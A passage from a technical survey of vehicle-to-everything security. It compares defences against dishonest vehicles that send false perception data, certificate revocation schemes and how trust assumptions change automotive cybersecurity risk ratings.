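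In simulated traffic, MADE caught 95.8% of malicious senders and wrongly removed 6.9% of honest ones. When the attackers' changes were half as large, it caught only 59.3%. On real recordings of a car and a roadside unit, it raised average precision from 0.280 to 0.593 under the strongest attack but lowered it from 0.650 to 0.606 when there was no attack, probably because it sometimes rejected the car's only partner.

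The match test gives no information about a pedestrian whom the receiver cannot detect on its own, so a malicious sender could hide that pedestrian, or invent another, without affecting the match score.

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *CP-Guard+*, avoid running the perception model repeatedly by training a classifier to recognise malicious senders from the difference between the sender's feature map and the receiver's. Because existing datasets contained only honest vehicles, they built a dataset with simulated attacks. They point out that false feature maps look very similar to honest ones and that traffic scenes vary enough to cause many false alarms. Their training method therefore pushes the two classes further apart.

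CP-Guard+ depends on real attacks resembling the simulated ones. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in a related approach, which trains the perception model itself to withstand attacks. A model trained against one attack scored 0.756 against that attack but only 0.432 against a different one. ROBOSAC, which needs no examples of attacks, scored 0.745 against the second attack.

### Trust scores instead of exclusion

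LUCIA, the defence by Wang and colleagues, keeps every sender but reduces the influence of those that disagree with the rest. The receiver averages each feature map over large areas, which hides small positioning errors, and measures how far each map is from all the others. If Dᵢ is the total distance for vehicle i, its trust score is:

trustᵢ = 1 − e^Dᵢ / (e^D₁ + … + e^Dₙ)

Suppose two honest maps differ by 1 unit and an attacker's map differs from each of them by 5. Each honest vehicle's differences add up to 6, and the attacker's add up to 10. The attacker's trust is then about 0.04 and each honest vehicle's is about 0.98. The receiver multiplies each sender's attention score and final weight by its trust, so the attacker contributes almost nothing.

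LUCIA's calculation takes about a millisecond, compared with 0.3 to 1 second for ROBOSAC on the same test vehicle. When SOMBRA tried to hide one object that the receiver could see, LUCIA preserved it in 86% to 95% of cases. For objects that only other cars could see, the rate fell to between 38% and 72%. Cooperative perception exists mainly to detect such objects, so the lower range better measures LUCIA's protection.

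The formula treats the receiver's own map like any other. With just two vehicles, both have the same total distance and receive a trust of 0.5, so LUCIA cannot identify which one is lying. To do so, it needs at least one more vehicle, and the honest maps have to resemble each other more than they resemble the attacker's.

MATE, which Hallyburton and Pajic published in 2025, keeps a running trust score for each vehicle. According to *All Vehicles Can Lie*, it tracks objects, works out what each vehicle should be able to see, and updates the score by how consistent the observations are. Such a score can tolerate an occasional error, but it needs time to form, which brief encounters between cars may not allow. MATE still blamed honest vehicles in the TrustFlip tests.

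### Where the honest majority matters

The honest-majority assumption is that most vehicles observing a scene report truthfully. It matters for defences that judge senders by comparing them with one another, such as LUCIA, and for CAD when it assigns blame. Defences that rely on the receiver's sensors do not need an honest majority where those sensors can see.

Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical and too expensive for an attacker to control every vehicle around a victim on a busy road. This argument is much weaker against a Sybil attack or a malicious update, because neither requires the attacker to buy and alter each car.

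A defence can detect attackers much less reliably when it can only compare senders with one another. One variant of MADE uses no stored examples of honest data and instead looks for senders whose results lie far from the median. With two independent attackers among three senders, its average precision was 0.349, compared with 0.560 for the standard version. With three attackers, it was 0.239, compared with 0.485.

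### False data in blind areas

An honest vehicle cannot use its own sensors to check reports about areas those sensors don't cover. *GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack called blind area confusion that exploits this weakness. The attacker joins as a normal participant and requests the victim's feature map. It runs the perception model on that map alone to find what the victim can detect unaided, then again with its own data added. Objects that appear only in the combined result are ones the victim cannot see.

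The attacker places both kinds of object on a grid and expands outwards from them to divide the scene into areas the victim sees well and areas it does not. It then concentrates its changes in the blind areas and keeps the resulting errors small. ROBOSAC and MADE both compare the combined result with the receiver's own, so they have little information for detecting changes in the blind areas.

GCP, the defence in the same paper, combines a check of the current frame with a check over time. For the check over time, a neural network with a memory reconstructs how objects have recently moved in areas where the receiver has low confidence, and a poor reconstruction counts as evidence against the sender. Under blind area confusion, GCP's average precision was up to 34.69% higher than that of the best earlier defences, and under other attacks it was 5% to 8% higher.

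GCP assumes that false data disturbs the normal pattern of movement, instead of relying on a majority. Tao and colleagues observe that many attackers alternate between false and honest messages, so the honest messages can serve as a reference for the false ones. An attacker who lies from the first message and moves a ghost pedestrian at walking pace would provide no such contrast. The blind area confusion attack targets defences that check one frame at a time, so GCP's success against it does not show whether GCP would work against an attacker who plans several frames ahead, as the PosePert attacker does.

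### Several attackers at once

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, tested what happens to these defences as the number of attackers grows. They used the Pretend Benign attack, which also places its errors where the receiver has little data, on the perception model Where2comm. Average precision without an attack was 0.91. The table gives it under attack:

| Defence | One attacker | Two | Three | Four |
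|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| ROBOSAC | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| LUCIA | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| GLST | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

LUCIA was the best defence against one attacker, but it was almost useless against two and worse than no defence against three. He et al. explain that malicious feature maps can resemble one another, which makes each look more consistent and raises its trust score.

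Another reason is that LUCIA can reduce only one vehicle's trust to 0 at a time, because the amounts its formula subtracts from the vehicles' trust always add up to 1. Two equally suspicious attackers keep a trust of at least 0.5 each, and four keep at least 0.75. In the tests with two attackers, LUCIA gave attackers an average trust of 0.62 and honest vehicles 0.68.

ROBOSAC scored low against a single attacker but 0.75 against two. One attacker probably changed the output too little to cross ROBOSAC's threshold, whereas two changed it enough for the receiver to reject the group.

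GLST combines three comparisons, with the weights in brackets:

- how far a sender's whole feature map is from the other vehicles' maps (0.3)
- how far it departs from a reference map in areas where the receiver is uncertain but its sensors respond strongly (0.5)
- how closely its spatial pattern in those areas resembles the receiver's (0.2)

GLST assumes an honest receiver rather than an honest majority, and it always gives the receiver the best score in the first comparison. But when more than three vehicles take part, the second comparison uses a reference map that averages all their maps, weighted by their scores from the first. Attackers who agreed on the same false content could raise their scores in the first comparison and pull the reference map towards their version.

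He and colleagues present GLST as a defence against coordinated attackers, but in their tests each attacker optimised its data independently. They also did not test an attacker who knew how GLST assigns trust. The results are good evidence that LUCIA fails against several attackers, but weaker evidence that GLST would withstand a group working together.

### When the receiver may be deceived too

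ROBOSAC, MADE, GCP and GLST all assume that the receiver's own perception is reliable. *All Vehicles Can Lie* drops this assumption, because an attacker can corrupt the receiver's data by firing laser pulses at its LiDAR or intercepting the data. Its threat model excludes attackers who control the receiver's computer, since they could switch the defence off.

The paper's method, pseudo-random Bayesian inference (PRBI), uses the previous frame as its reference. It measures how many objects match between two successive frames:

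similarity = matched objects / (objects before + objects now − matched objects)

If two frames each contain 20 objects and 18 match, the similarity is 18/22, or 0.82. Measured values were around 0.8 in normal traffic and rarely above 0.3 under attack.

When the similarity drops, the receiver divides all vehicles, including itself, into two groups. It runs perception on each group and compares both results with the last reliable frame. A group that passes is probably free of liars. If vehicles joined the groups by coin toss, a group would contain none of k liars with probability 1/2ᵏ. So if a quarter of the checks pass, there are probably two liars. A group containing a liar should never pass, so over several frames only the honest vehicles accumulate passes. The receiver uses these counts to estimate how likely each vehicle is to be honest and groups the most suspicious vehicles together.

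With five vehicles, PRBI needed 2.5 checks per frame on average, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC and 6.7 for the sampling method in *CP-Guard*. It identified every malicious vehicle, usually within two to five frames. With two attackers, it also misclassified 6% of honest vehicles as malicious. Using the perception model V2VNet, it recovered between 79% and 87% of the average precision lost to three standard attacks.

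PRBI takes much longer with larger groups. With the same share of attackers, it needed about 100 frames for 15 vehicles and up to 500 for 20. At ten frames a second, that is about 10 seconds and up to 50 seconds, longer than many cars would stay near each other.

PRBI needs only one honest vehicle, but it also assumes that the first frame is correct and that the same vehicles remain malicious throughout. It detects only large changes from its reference. If an attacker removes one of 20 objects and the other 19 still match, the similarity is 19/20, or 0.95, which is higher than in normal traffic. The receiver would accept the frame, and the object would already be missing from the reference used in the next comparison. The main experiments did not test this kind of attack or an attacker who knew the method.

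### Attackers who know the defence

An insider who owns a participating car could study its defences as well as its perception model. ROBOSAC's original tests used standard attacks designed without regard to the defence. The researchers behind CAD, MADE and LUCIA went further and let the attackers adapt:

| Defence | What the attacker did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | Sent a false map that avoided conflicts with the other maps | Detected 81–84% of targeted attacks |
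| CAD | Created conflicts to remove as much as possible from the combined map | Using only the receiver's map, detected 70–78% of invented objects and 24–29% of missing ones, including ordinary errors |
| MADE | Controlled two or three senders and designed their data jointly | Average precision of 0.538 and 0.440, compared with 0.574 and 0.496 for a perfect defence |
| LUCIA | Copied the receiver's feature map and made only small changes to it | Preserved the target in 87–90% of cases on three models and 56% on V2VAM |

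CAD withstood the first strategy because a false map cannot change what honest vehicles see, and the receiver still compares their maps with its detected objects. Under the second strategy, the receiver can identify the attacker if the attacker's map conflicts with its own. In areas the receiver cannot see, conflicts between the attacker's map and those of honest vehicles can remove the honest vehicles' evidence without showing which vehicle caused the conflict.

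In MADE's experiment, all three of the receiver's partners were attackers, so a perfect defence would have used only the receiver's own sensors. MADE scored lower than those sensors alone, so cooperating did slight harm. The attackers coordinated to spread the damage among themselves, but they did not design their data specifically to pass both of MADE's detection tests.

LUCIA's test gave the attacker the receiver's exact feature map in real time, which is more than a real attacker would have. But the attacker only tried to stay close to that map while hiding the target, and did not account for the trust score. An attacker who did might do better. Wang and colleagues say LUCIA keeps a success rate above 90% against this attacker, but only one of the four models reached that level.

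An attacker may also benefit from having its false data detected. ROBOSAC falls back on the receiver's own sensors when it runs out of time, which lowered average precision from 0.813 with five honest partners to 0.635. An insider who sends obviously false data under several identities could use up the receiver's attempts in every frame and keep it from cooperating with anyone. This would have much the same effect as jamming, but without radio interference for the receiver to detect.

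## Whether a dishonest participant can be removed in time

A receiving car has only seconds to judge a message. A central authority can take longer and compare reports from many cars, so it may identify a liar that no single receiver could. Revocation, which makes other cars stop accepting a participant's messages, comes too late for the first driver who brakes because of a false breakdown report. Its value depends on how many more drivers the attacker can reach before it takes effect.

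### From the first report to a decision

Brecht and colleagues illustrate the American process with a car that broadcasts a position three metres to one side of its true one, so that it appears to be in the path of oncoming traffic. Oncoming cars warn their drivers of a collision that never happens, and they store the messages that triggered the warning. Each then sends a report containing those messages, the certificates that came with them, and its own certificate and signature.

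The reporting car encrypts its report so that only the misbehaviour authority can read it. The registration authority mixes the report with those from other cars before forwarding it, so that the misbehaviour authority cannot reconstruct the reporter's route.

The misbehaviour authority must then determine how many reports concern the same car. Three drivers who met the car at different times may have recorded three different pseudonym certificates, so their reports appear to concern three different cars. The misbehaviour authority asks the pseudonym authority for the encrypted components used to compute the number in each certificate. It then asks one of the two linkage authorities whether two components belong to the same car, and the linkage authority can answer yes or no.

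Brecht and colleagues recommend that both authorities require a signed authorisation for every request, limit the number of requests and keep logs for auditors. They do not say how much evidence is enough to revoke a car's credentials, and they expect the detection rules to keep changing for as long as the system runs.

### Linkage values

The number in each certificate is its linkage value. Each linkage authority begins with a secret random number for the car, called a seed. Every week it puts the seed through a hash function H, which is easy to calculate forwards and practically impossible to reverse:

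seed for week i = H(seed for week i − 1)

From each weekly seed, the authority derives one component for each of the car's certificates. The pseudonym authority combines the components from the two linkage authorities using exclusive-or, an operation that compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ:

linkage value = component 1 ⊕ component 2

If the two linkage authorities' components are 0110 and 1011, the certificate carries their XOR, 1101. The first authority cannot tell that 1101 belongs to its car, because the other component could be anything. If one authority produced the whole number, its staff could list all of a car's certificates and track the car.

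To revoke a car, the misbehaviour authority obtains the current week's seed from each of the two linkage authorities and publishes both seeds in a signed revocation list. Any car with the list can calculate the revoked car's linkage values from that week on, but not for earlier weeks, and reject messages that carry them. One entry of about 40 bytes therefore covers three years of certificates, or 3,120 at 20 a week. The registration authority also blacklists the car's enrolment certificate internally and refuses further requests, without telling the misbehaviour authority which enrolment certificate it is.

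*Privacy-preserving certificate linkage/revocation in VANETs without Linkage Authorities* (Simplicio, Cominetti and colleagues, 2018) identifies and fixes two weaknesses in this process that grow as the system issues and revokes more certificates. Both allow birthday attacks, which exploit the chance that two values in a very large set of random-looking values will match.

### How long the list takes to work

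Brecht and colleagues assume that every car can store a revocation list of at least 10,000 entries, about 400 kilobytes. In a fleet of 300 million, that covers one car in 30,000. If one car in 100,000 were dishonest, the list would need only 3,000 entries, but a malicious update that corrupted 23,000 cars would exceed the 10,000-entry minimum. The designers suggest that cars then keep the entries that matter most to them, such as those for nearby or especially dangerous senders, but the 2016 edition of the American security standard had no clear way to mark these.

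The revocation list also has to reach the cars. *Efficient, Scalable, and Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in VANETs* (Khodaei and Papadimitratos, 2018) cites figures showing that drivers spend an average of 46 minutes a day on the road, and a full list can take longer than a trip to arrive. Brecht and colleagues propose that cars pass the list to one another, and cite a simulation in which a single roadside unit supplied the Zurich area within a few hours.

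Khodaei and Papadimitratos speed up delivery of the revocation list by sending each car only the entries relevant to its region and the duration of its trip. They split the list into pieces and put a short fingerprint of the pieces into some of the certificates that cars already broadcast, so a receiver can reject fake pieces with little computation. In their evaluation, the list reached 95% of the vehicles in a 50-by-50-kilometre area within 15 seconds, more than 40 times faster than the best earlier method. In their system, cars fetch short-lived certificates on demand, which Brecht and colleagues considered unrealistic for most cars.

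Those 15 seconds begin only after the authority decides to revoke a car, and that decision may take much longer. *Protecting Vehicular Networks Privacy in the Presence of a Single Adversarial Authority*, by Chen, Chang and colleagues, simulates 14,337 vehicles, 716 of them dishonest. It assumes that a dishonest car misbehaves 1% of the time and that each neighbour has a 1% chance of noticing. In three weeks, the dishonest cars received 237 correct accusations, about one for every three of them.

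At that rate, a dishonest car would take about 45 weeks to collect five accusations, the threshold in one of the experiments. A car that lied constantly would reach it in about three days. Both figures depend on assumed rates, but they suggest that gathering evidence could take far longer than distributing the list, especially for an attacker who lies only occasionally.

### Letting certificates expire

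Europe's system uses passive revocation, in which the authorities stop issuing certificates to an expelled car and let its existing ones expire. If cars load new certificates every week and each lasts a week, an expelled car can continue for at most seven days. If 1,000 equipped cars a day pass an attacker at the roadside, that delay exposes up to 7,000 of them. The American design stores one to three years' certificates in each car, so it depends on the revocation list. Without that list, an expelled car could continue for up to three years.

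Passive revocation is simple because receivers have no list to download, store or check, but Khodaei and Papadimitratos call the delay before it takes effect an unacceptable window of vulnerability. In *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems*, Yoshizawa, Singelée and colleagues (2022) attribute other gaps in the European standards to incoherent and inconsistent specifications.

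Shorter certificate lifetimes would reduce the time a dishonest car stays trusted, but cars would have to connect more often. A compromise is to load a car with encrypted certificates for a long period, such as 25 years, and send it a key each week to unlock that week's batch. The car only has to receive the key, and the authorities expel it by no longer sending one. An expelled car can still use the batch it has already unlocked, so Khodaei and Papadimitratos argue that a revocation list is needed for that week too.

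### Ordering a car to revoke itself

A third approach is self-revocation. The authority broadcasts an order naming a pseudonym, and the security chip in the car that holds that pseudonym disables or deletes the car's credentials. Receivers then do not need a long revocation list, and the authority does not have to find out whose car it is.

In *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols*, Whitefield, Chen and colleagues (2017) examined REWIRE, an early revocation scheme, using software that searches for ways to break a protocol's guarantees. In the simplest version, a car could escape a revocation order by changing its pseudonym first. In a second version, an attacker could forge the confirmation, so the authority would believe it had revoked a car that was still active. The researchers designed a version without these flaws, but they assumed that a vehicle cannot ignore the order. An owner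 who controls the car's software could block the order before it reaches the chip that would carry it out.

*Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials*, by Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues (NDSS 2024), proposes a way to revoke a car's credentials even if its owner blocks revocation messages. The authority regularly broadcasts a signed "heartbeat" containing the time and a list of pseudonyms awaiting revocation. If the chip that signs the car's messages finds one of its own pseudonyms on the list, it stops signing. The chip stamps each message with the time from its clock, which advances only when it receives a heartbeat. If the owner blocks the heartbeats, the clock stops and other cars soon reject the car's messages as too old.

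The age limit T on messages determines the maximum delay. Suppose the authority revokes a car at time t and the owner blocks every later heartbeat. The car's last messages carry the time t, and receivers accept them until their own clocks pass t + T. Those clocks may be up to T behind, so no receiver accepts the messages after t + 2T. If T is 30 seconds, the maximum delay is one minute.

The owner cannot wait and resume later, because the chip also revokes itself if it receives a message stamped more than T ahead of its clock, so each pseudonym needs to stay on the list for only a period T. In the researchers' model with 800 pseudonyms, the list almost never reached 17 entries, even when a fifth of participants were attackers.

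The scheme was tested on 400 simulated vehicles, a tenth of them malicious, over a network that dropped 40% of heartbeats and delayed another 40%. The table shows how long other vehicles kept accepting a revoked vehicle's messages.

| What the revoked car and the receivers did | Median delay |
|---|---|
| The car passed every heartbeat to its chip | 17 seconds |
| The car blocked heartbeats that named it | 32 seconds |
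| The car blocked them, but receivers also checked the list | 20 seconds |

In the second case, 99% of revocations took effect within 40 seconds. Encrypting the heartbeats made evasion even harder, because the attacker could not tell which ones to block. Many attackers who guessed which to block lost track of the correct time and disabled their own chips before the authority named them.

This is strong evidence that self-revocation can work even when an attacker blocks the revocation order. The guarantee depends on every car having a chip that the attacker cannot open. An attacker who has copied keys out of the chip can stamp messages with any time, and the heartbeat list would not stop them for long because it drops each entry after 30 seconds.

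The scheme also needs much better coverage than cars have today. An honest car that misses heartbeats for longer than T may revoke itself when contact resumes, and the infrastructure then has to restore it. A jammer could cause this deliberately. Scopelliti and colleagues expect this to add little harm, since jamming disconnects a car anyway, but a revoked car stays silent after the jamming ends, until it is restored. They suggest a larger T where coverage is poor. With T at 15 minutes, the maximum delay would be half an hour, still far shorter than a week.

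### Catching repeat offenders without tracking drivers

Finding a repeat offender means linking certificates, and some of those certificates belong to innocent cars. Chen, Chang and colleagues show how this could expose drivers' movements in an early version of the American design. If the misbehaviour authority sends a linkage authority accusations between pseudonyms and gets back the same accusations between vehicles, it learns which certificates belong to the same car, even for cars with only one mistaken complaint. The reporters' certificates need linking too, because otherwise one car could use its 20 certificates to make 20 accusations.

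If revocation requires three accusations and a car has one, a dishonest misbehaviour authority could invent two more and request the car's seeds as if to revoke it. It could then use the seeds to recognise all of the car's later certificates, and it could repeat this with any car it chooses.

In one proposal, the linkage authority counts the accusations and returns only a table of totals under random labels, with random noise added to each total. The noise makes it hard to learn anything by inserting a false accusation and seeing what changes, but it also causes some honest drivers to lose their credentials. With a threshold of ten accusations, the false-positive rate was 33% at the strongest privacy setting, 14% and 4% at the next two, and about 2% or less at the weaker ones.

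Brecht and colleagues' later recommendations on authorisation, request limits and audits answer part of this criticism. They would make such abuse easier to discover, but a misbehaviour authority could still obtain a car's seeds with convincing false reports.

Revoking a car also reduces its driver's privacy. As Khodaei and Papadimitratos point out, publishing a week's seeds lets anyone who recorded the car's messages link the ones it sent earlier that week. If the authority revokes an honest car by mistake, its driver loses this privacy too.

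Some proposed systems avoid central records by letting each car's chip create its own pseudonyms, which no authority can trace to the car. Scopelliti and colleagues note that the authorities may then be unable to recognise a revoked car when it applies to enrol again, a problem the researchers leave unresolved.

### False accusations

A group of insiders could try to have an honest car expelled by reporting it. They cannot invent its messages, because a report includes the signed originals. If a signed message claims a speed of 600 miles per hour, the authority can tell from the message alone that it is false. But if a message places a car in the left-hand lane, the authority has to rely on witnesses who say the car was elsewhere, and the witnesses may be lying.

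Chen, Chang and colleagues simulated 71 colluding accusers. Their defence counts how many cars each reporter accuses and discards reports from those who accuse far more often than average. It detected every colluder who accused at least 1% of the cars they met, but at most 23% of those who accused one car in 100,000.

The researchers argue that such cautious attackers can harm only a few cars. That would limit the damage to the system as a whole, but it would not protect a particular victim. With a threshold of five, five accomplices could expel one chosen car by reporting it once each, and none would stand out. Honest witnesses can also accuse an honest car if someone has deceived its sensors, for example with a specially shaped object.

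In the American design, a wrongly revoked car cannot be reinstated quickly. Simplicio and colleagues propose a way to revoke cars temporarily, intended for cases such as theft. An authority could also use it to suspend a suspected car while checking the evidence, which would limit the harm from a mistake.

### Dishonest staff

Revoking a car through the American list requires five authorities to cooperate, and any of them could obstruct it. A corrupt employee at a linkage authority could supply the wrong seed, and one at the registration authority could leave a car off the blacklist and keep sending it certificates. Audits might reveal this later, but the car would remain active in the meantime.

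Dishonest staff could also expel honest cars. Brecht and colleagues limit the damage by assigning each device to a particular series of revocation lists, so a compromised list signer can revoke only the devices it is responsible for. A dishonest signer could still do a lot of harm within that group.

Under the American design, one organisation must not run certain roles together, such as both linkage authorities, or the pseudonym authority and either the registration authority or a linkage authority. 5GAA's draft policy for North America lists all these roles under the credential provider. If one company ran them all, drivers' privacy would depend on its internal controls. Simplicio and colleagues propose removing the linkage authorities, which would cut costs and leave one fewer place for staff to collude.

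### What operates in 2026

Certificates are already issued commercially in the United States, according to *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security* (2024), a factsheet from the USDOT's ITS Joint Program Office. Misbehaviour reporting is less advanced, although both the United States and Europe have standards for it. INTEGRITY Security Services and several equipment makers have tested misbehaviour detection and reporting at a federal highway research centre. 5GAA's draft includes the roles of misbehaviour authority, linkage authority and list signer, but no common policy requires providers to perform them.

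According to ISO/TC 204, Europe's common policy covers misbehaviour reporting. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Misbehaviour Detection and Reporting to Misbehaviour Authority* (2021) reviewed the research behind plans for this reporting. In the French project SCA, which ended in 2020, researchers tested the in-vehicle checks on real roads but the central authority's analysis only in simulation.

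It is unclear whether any misbehaviour authority in either region handles reports from ordinary traffic. Europe can remove a root authority from its trust list, which would eventually exclude every device that depends on that root. This could stop a rogue authority, but it is far too drastic for one dishonest car.

A credential provider that learns of a dishonest car by other means, such as a police investigation, can still refuse it new certificates. But under the design by Brecht and colleagues, an American car could already hold up to three years' supply, and any receiver without a working revocation list would keep accepting the car's messages until those certificates ran out.

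## How trust assumptions change the risk rating

Carmakers and standards bodies cannot defend against every attack, so they rank attacks with a threat analysis and risk assessment, which combines a rating of the harm an attack would do with a rating of how feasible it is. Assumptions about who can get valid credentials, how well cars protect them and how quickly the authorities withdraw them mostly affect the feasibility rating. Two competent assessors who agree about what a false message would do to the receiving car can therefore still rate the risk differently.

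### From harm and effort to a rating

The main cybersecurity standard for new cars, ISO/SAE 21434 (*Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*), defines risk as a combination of impact and attack feasibility. An assessor lists what is worth protecting in the vehicle, works out the damage an attack on each item could cause, traces the steps an attacker would have to take and rates how feasible they are. Companies can choose their own scales. For example, Abuabed, Alsadeh and Taweel rate damage by its effect on safety, operation, finances, privacy and legal compliance, and use a five-by-five grid to turn the damage and feasibility ratings into a risk level.

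ETSI (2025) prescribes the scales too, which makes its method easier to follow in an example. The assessor starts with the effort the attack requires, which is the sum of five scores:

- Time: 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 4 for up to a month, 7 for up to two months, and 19 for more than six.
- Expertise: 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert and 8 for several experts.
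- Knowledge of the system: 0 if it is public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive and 11 if critical.
- Opportunity: 0 for unlimited access, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate and 10 for difficult.
- Equipment: 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke and 9 for several bespoke items.

Next, the assessor combines the attacker's motivation and capability into a threat level, which has five grades from negligible to critical. The assessor then uses effort and threat level to assign a likelihood of 1, 2 or 3. The table shows two of the five grades.

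| Effort score | Likelihood, moderate threat level | Likelihood, critical threat level |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 3 | 3 |
| 10–13 | 3 | 3 |
| 14–19 | 2 | 3 |
| 20–24 | 1 | 3 |
| 25 or more | 1 | 2 |

Impact also runs from 1 to 3. Repeated attacks can add a point or two, but the total cannot exceed 3. Risk is likelihood multiplied by impact. A result of 1 or 2 is minor, 3 or 4 is major, and 6 or 9 is critical.

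An attack with the highest impact always scores at least 3, so no security measure can reduce its risk below major unless it also reduces the impact. ETSI considers impact mostly fixed unless the system's design or purpose changes. This is why misuse of test mode remained a major risk in its May 2026 analysis, even with countermeasures.

### What published assessments assumed about registration

The 2021 study of perception messages by Ansari and colleagues used a simpler method, rating each attack high, medium or low for reproducibility, impact and stealthiness and taking the majority as the overall risk. They point out that signatures force an attacker to have valid credentials. None of their three criteria covers how hard those are to get, so in effect they assumed that the attacker was already registered.

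The paper's most serious risk rating depends on the assumption that the attacker already controls a car. The rating is for an attack in which a car misreports how far away an object is, so that the object seems to appear suddenly in front of another vehicle. The paper rates the attack's reproducibility as high because the attacker can change the values before the car signs them. If an assessor lowered reproducibility to medium because the attacker first has to get control of a car, the overall risk would fall from high to medium.

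Their assumption about removal has the opposite effect. Five attacks get the lowest stealthiness score because each message carries the attacker's certificate, but the certificate helps only if someone acts on it. If those five scores rose to medium, three attacks they rate as low risk would become medium risk.

The ratings are rough in other ways. The paper's tables contain one high, six medium and nine low risks, which does not match the totals in its text. The text also describes nearly all the attacks as highly reproducible, but the tables give that rating to three of the 16. Attacks that need no credentials do not always rate lower than insider attacks. For example, blinding a car's sensors with lasers and an insider's false claim that an occupied area is free are both medium risks.

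*Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks* (Zhang, Mao and Feng, 2026) reports on the first year of a USDOT-funded project and publishes no risk ratings. It includes insiders, such as a disgruntled employee, among the possible attackers and lists false shared sensor data as a threat. It recommends stating assumptions about attackers explicitly, but makes none about how an attacker would become registered.

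The researchers simulated two attacks that need no credentials. One uses a projector to slow down a car's object detection, and the other floods the radio channel so that messages arrive late or not at all. They applied both to 278 recorded pairs of vehicles at a roundabout in Michigan, chosen because an attack was likely to cause danger there. Without an attack, none of the pairs came within half a second of a collision. Under the projector attack, 251 did, and 49 of those crashed. Under the radio attack, 188 did, and 10 of those crashed. The researchers picked the most harmful timing for each case, so these results are close to the worst case. They still give good reason not to assume that an outsider's attack has a low impact.

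For the *EU Coordinated Risk Assessment* (2026) by the NIS Cooperation Group, a body of EU member states, national experts identified 107 risks to connected and automated vehicles. They rated 14 as critical in impact and medium in likelihood, the highest combination that any risk received. None of the 14 involves a registered car sending false V2X messages. Several involve parties that already have legitimate access, such as a manufacturer that a hostile state forces to install malicious software. Registration does not stop such an attacker, since the manufacturer itself enrols the cars.

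*Security Threats in Intelligent Transportation Systems and Their Risk Levels* applies ETSI's method to V2X and assumes expert attackers who need between a day and a week to develop an attack, which accounts for 7 points of effort. It treats a valid station that sends false information as an attacker, so it too assumes that this attacker is already registered. Brecht and colleagues describe the opposite approach, in which assessors assumed that secure hardware protected every key and that cars only warned their drivers.

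### Rating one false object report

Suppose the owner of an equipped car wants an automated car to brake hard, and reports a pedestrian who doesn't exist. The starting assumptions are:

- A secure chip holds the car's keys, but the owner can alter the software that feeds data to the chip.
- The trust list contains only sound authorities.
- Receiving cars brake without waiting for a driver.
- No honest vehicle can see the place where the pedestrian is supposed to be.
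- Removing a dishonest car takes months.

An assessor might assume that altering the software would take an expert (6 points) up to a month (4), using restricted documents (3), easy access to the car (1) and standard equipment (0), for a total effort score of 14. If the attacker is interested but has modest resources, the threat level is moderate and the likelihood is 2. The impact is 3 because a sudden stop can injure people, so the risk is 6, which is critical.

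The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Effort | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 2 | 3 | 6, critical |
| The owner can copy the keys from ordinary memory | 11 | 3 | 3 | 9, critical |
| The chip signs only data from software the owner cannot alter | 25 | 1 | 3 | 3, major |
| The trust list admits an authority the attacker controls | 8 | 3 | 3 | 9, critical |
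| Receiving cars only warn their drivers | 14 | 2 | 2 | 4, major |
| An honest vehicle is in view some of the time | 17 | 2 | 3 | 6, critical |
| An honest vehicle is nearly always in view | 23 | 1 | 3 | 3, major |
| Removal takes hours | 14 | 2 | 3 | 6, critical |

The scores are judgements. If the effort in the starting case were 13 instead of 14, the risk would be 9, so the direction of each change is more reliable than the exact number.

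Moving the keys into a secure chip lowers the risk only from 9 to 6, which is still critical, because the owner can falsify the data before the chip signs it. The risk falls to major only if the protection also covers the software that supplies the chip's data, so that the attacker has to break the chip itself. That attack scores 25, assuming two months' work (7), an expert (6), sensitive knowledge (7), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4).

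An attacker who could get an authority onto the trust list would no longer have to alter a car. The score of 8 is based on a proficient attacker (3) who has a month (4), public information (0), easy access (1) and standard equipment (0). These assumptions may be realistic for the list's test level but probably not for full operation. The attacker could also create thousands of false vehicles, but this doesn't affect the risk score because the impact is already at its maximum of 3.

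Switching from automated control to a driver warning is the only change in the table that affects impact. A driver who gets a false warning can look at the road and ignore it, so the risk from the same message and attacker falls from critical to major. *A Systematic Review of Threat Analysis and Risk* similarly says a human can probably step in when someone attacks a level 3 car, where a driver is available to take over, but level 4 and 5 cars have to handle the attack without a driver's help.

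If an honest vehicle is in view, its contradicting report makes it harder for the attacker to find a suitable moment, so the opportunity score rises from 1 to 4 or 10. Only a score of 10 changes the risk. That score is realistic only if the attacker cannot choose the place, because an attacker who can wait on a quiet road still has an easy opportunity. It also assumes that the receiver can tell which report is false, and one honest car may not be enough for that.

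Under ETSI's method, an attack becomes practically impossible if the opportunity ends before the attacker can finish. ETSI gives the example of a key that changes every week but takes two weeks to break. An insider needs only a few seconds to report a false pedestrian, so removing the insider within hours comes too late to prevent the attack and does not change the risk.

Removing an attacker's car faster can lower the risk rating when cars only warn their drivers. One false warning has an impact of 2, but an attacker who continues for months adds at least a point for repetition, which raises the impact to 3 and the risk from 4 to 6, which is critical again. The extra point fits the concern in the 2018 assessment that many false warnings would lead drivers to switch the system off. If the authorities remove the car within hours, there may be too little repetition to add the point.

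All these ratings assume a moderate threat level. A highly motivated state with a large cyber force has a critical threat level, so even an effort score of 25 gives a likelihood of 2. The risk with a fully protected chip is then 6 instead of 3. The protection is still worthwhile because most potential attackers are not states, but it doesn't rule out a critical risk.

The method separates insiders from outsiders less clearly than one might expect. An outsider who sends the same report without credentials has no opportunity, because receivers discard the message. The likelihood is 1, but the impact of 3 still makes the risk major. If the outsider jams the channel instead, the effort might total 9, from a week's work (1), a proficient person (3), public knowledge (0), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4). The likelihood is then 3 and the impact is medium (2), because the car keeps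 its own sensors, so the risk is 6. This equals the insider's score in the starting case, although only the insider can choose what the other car perceives.

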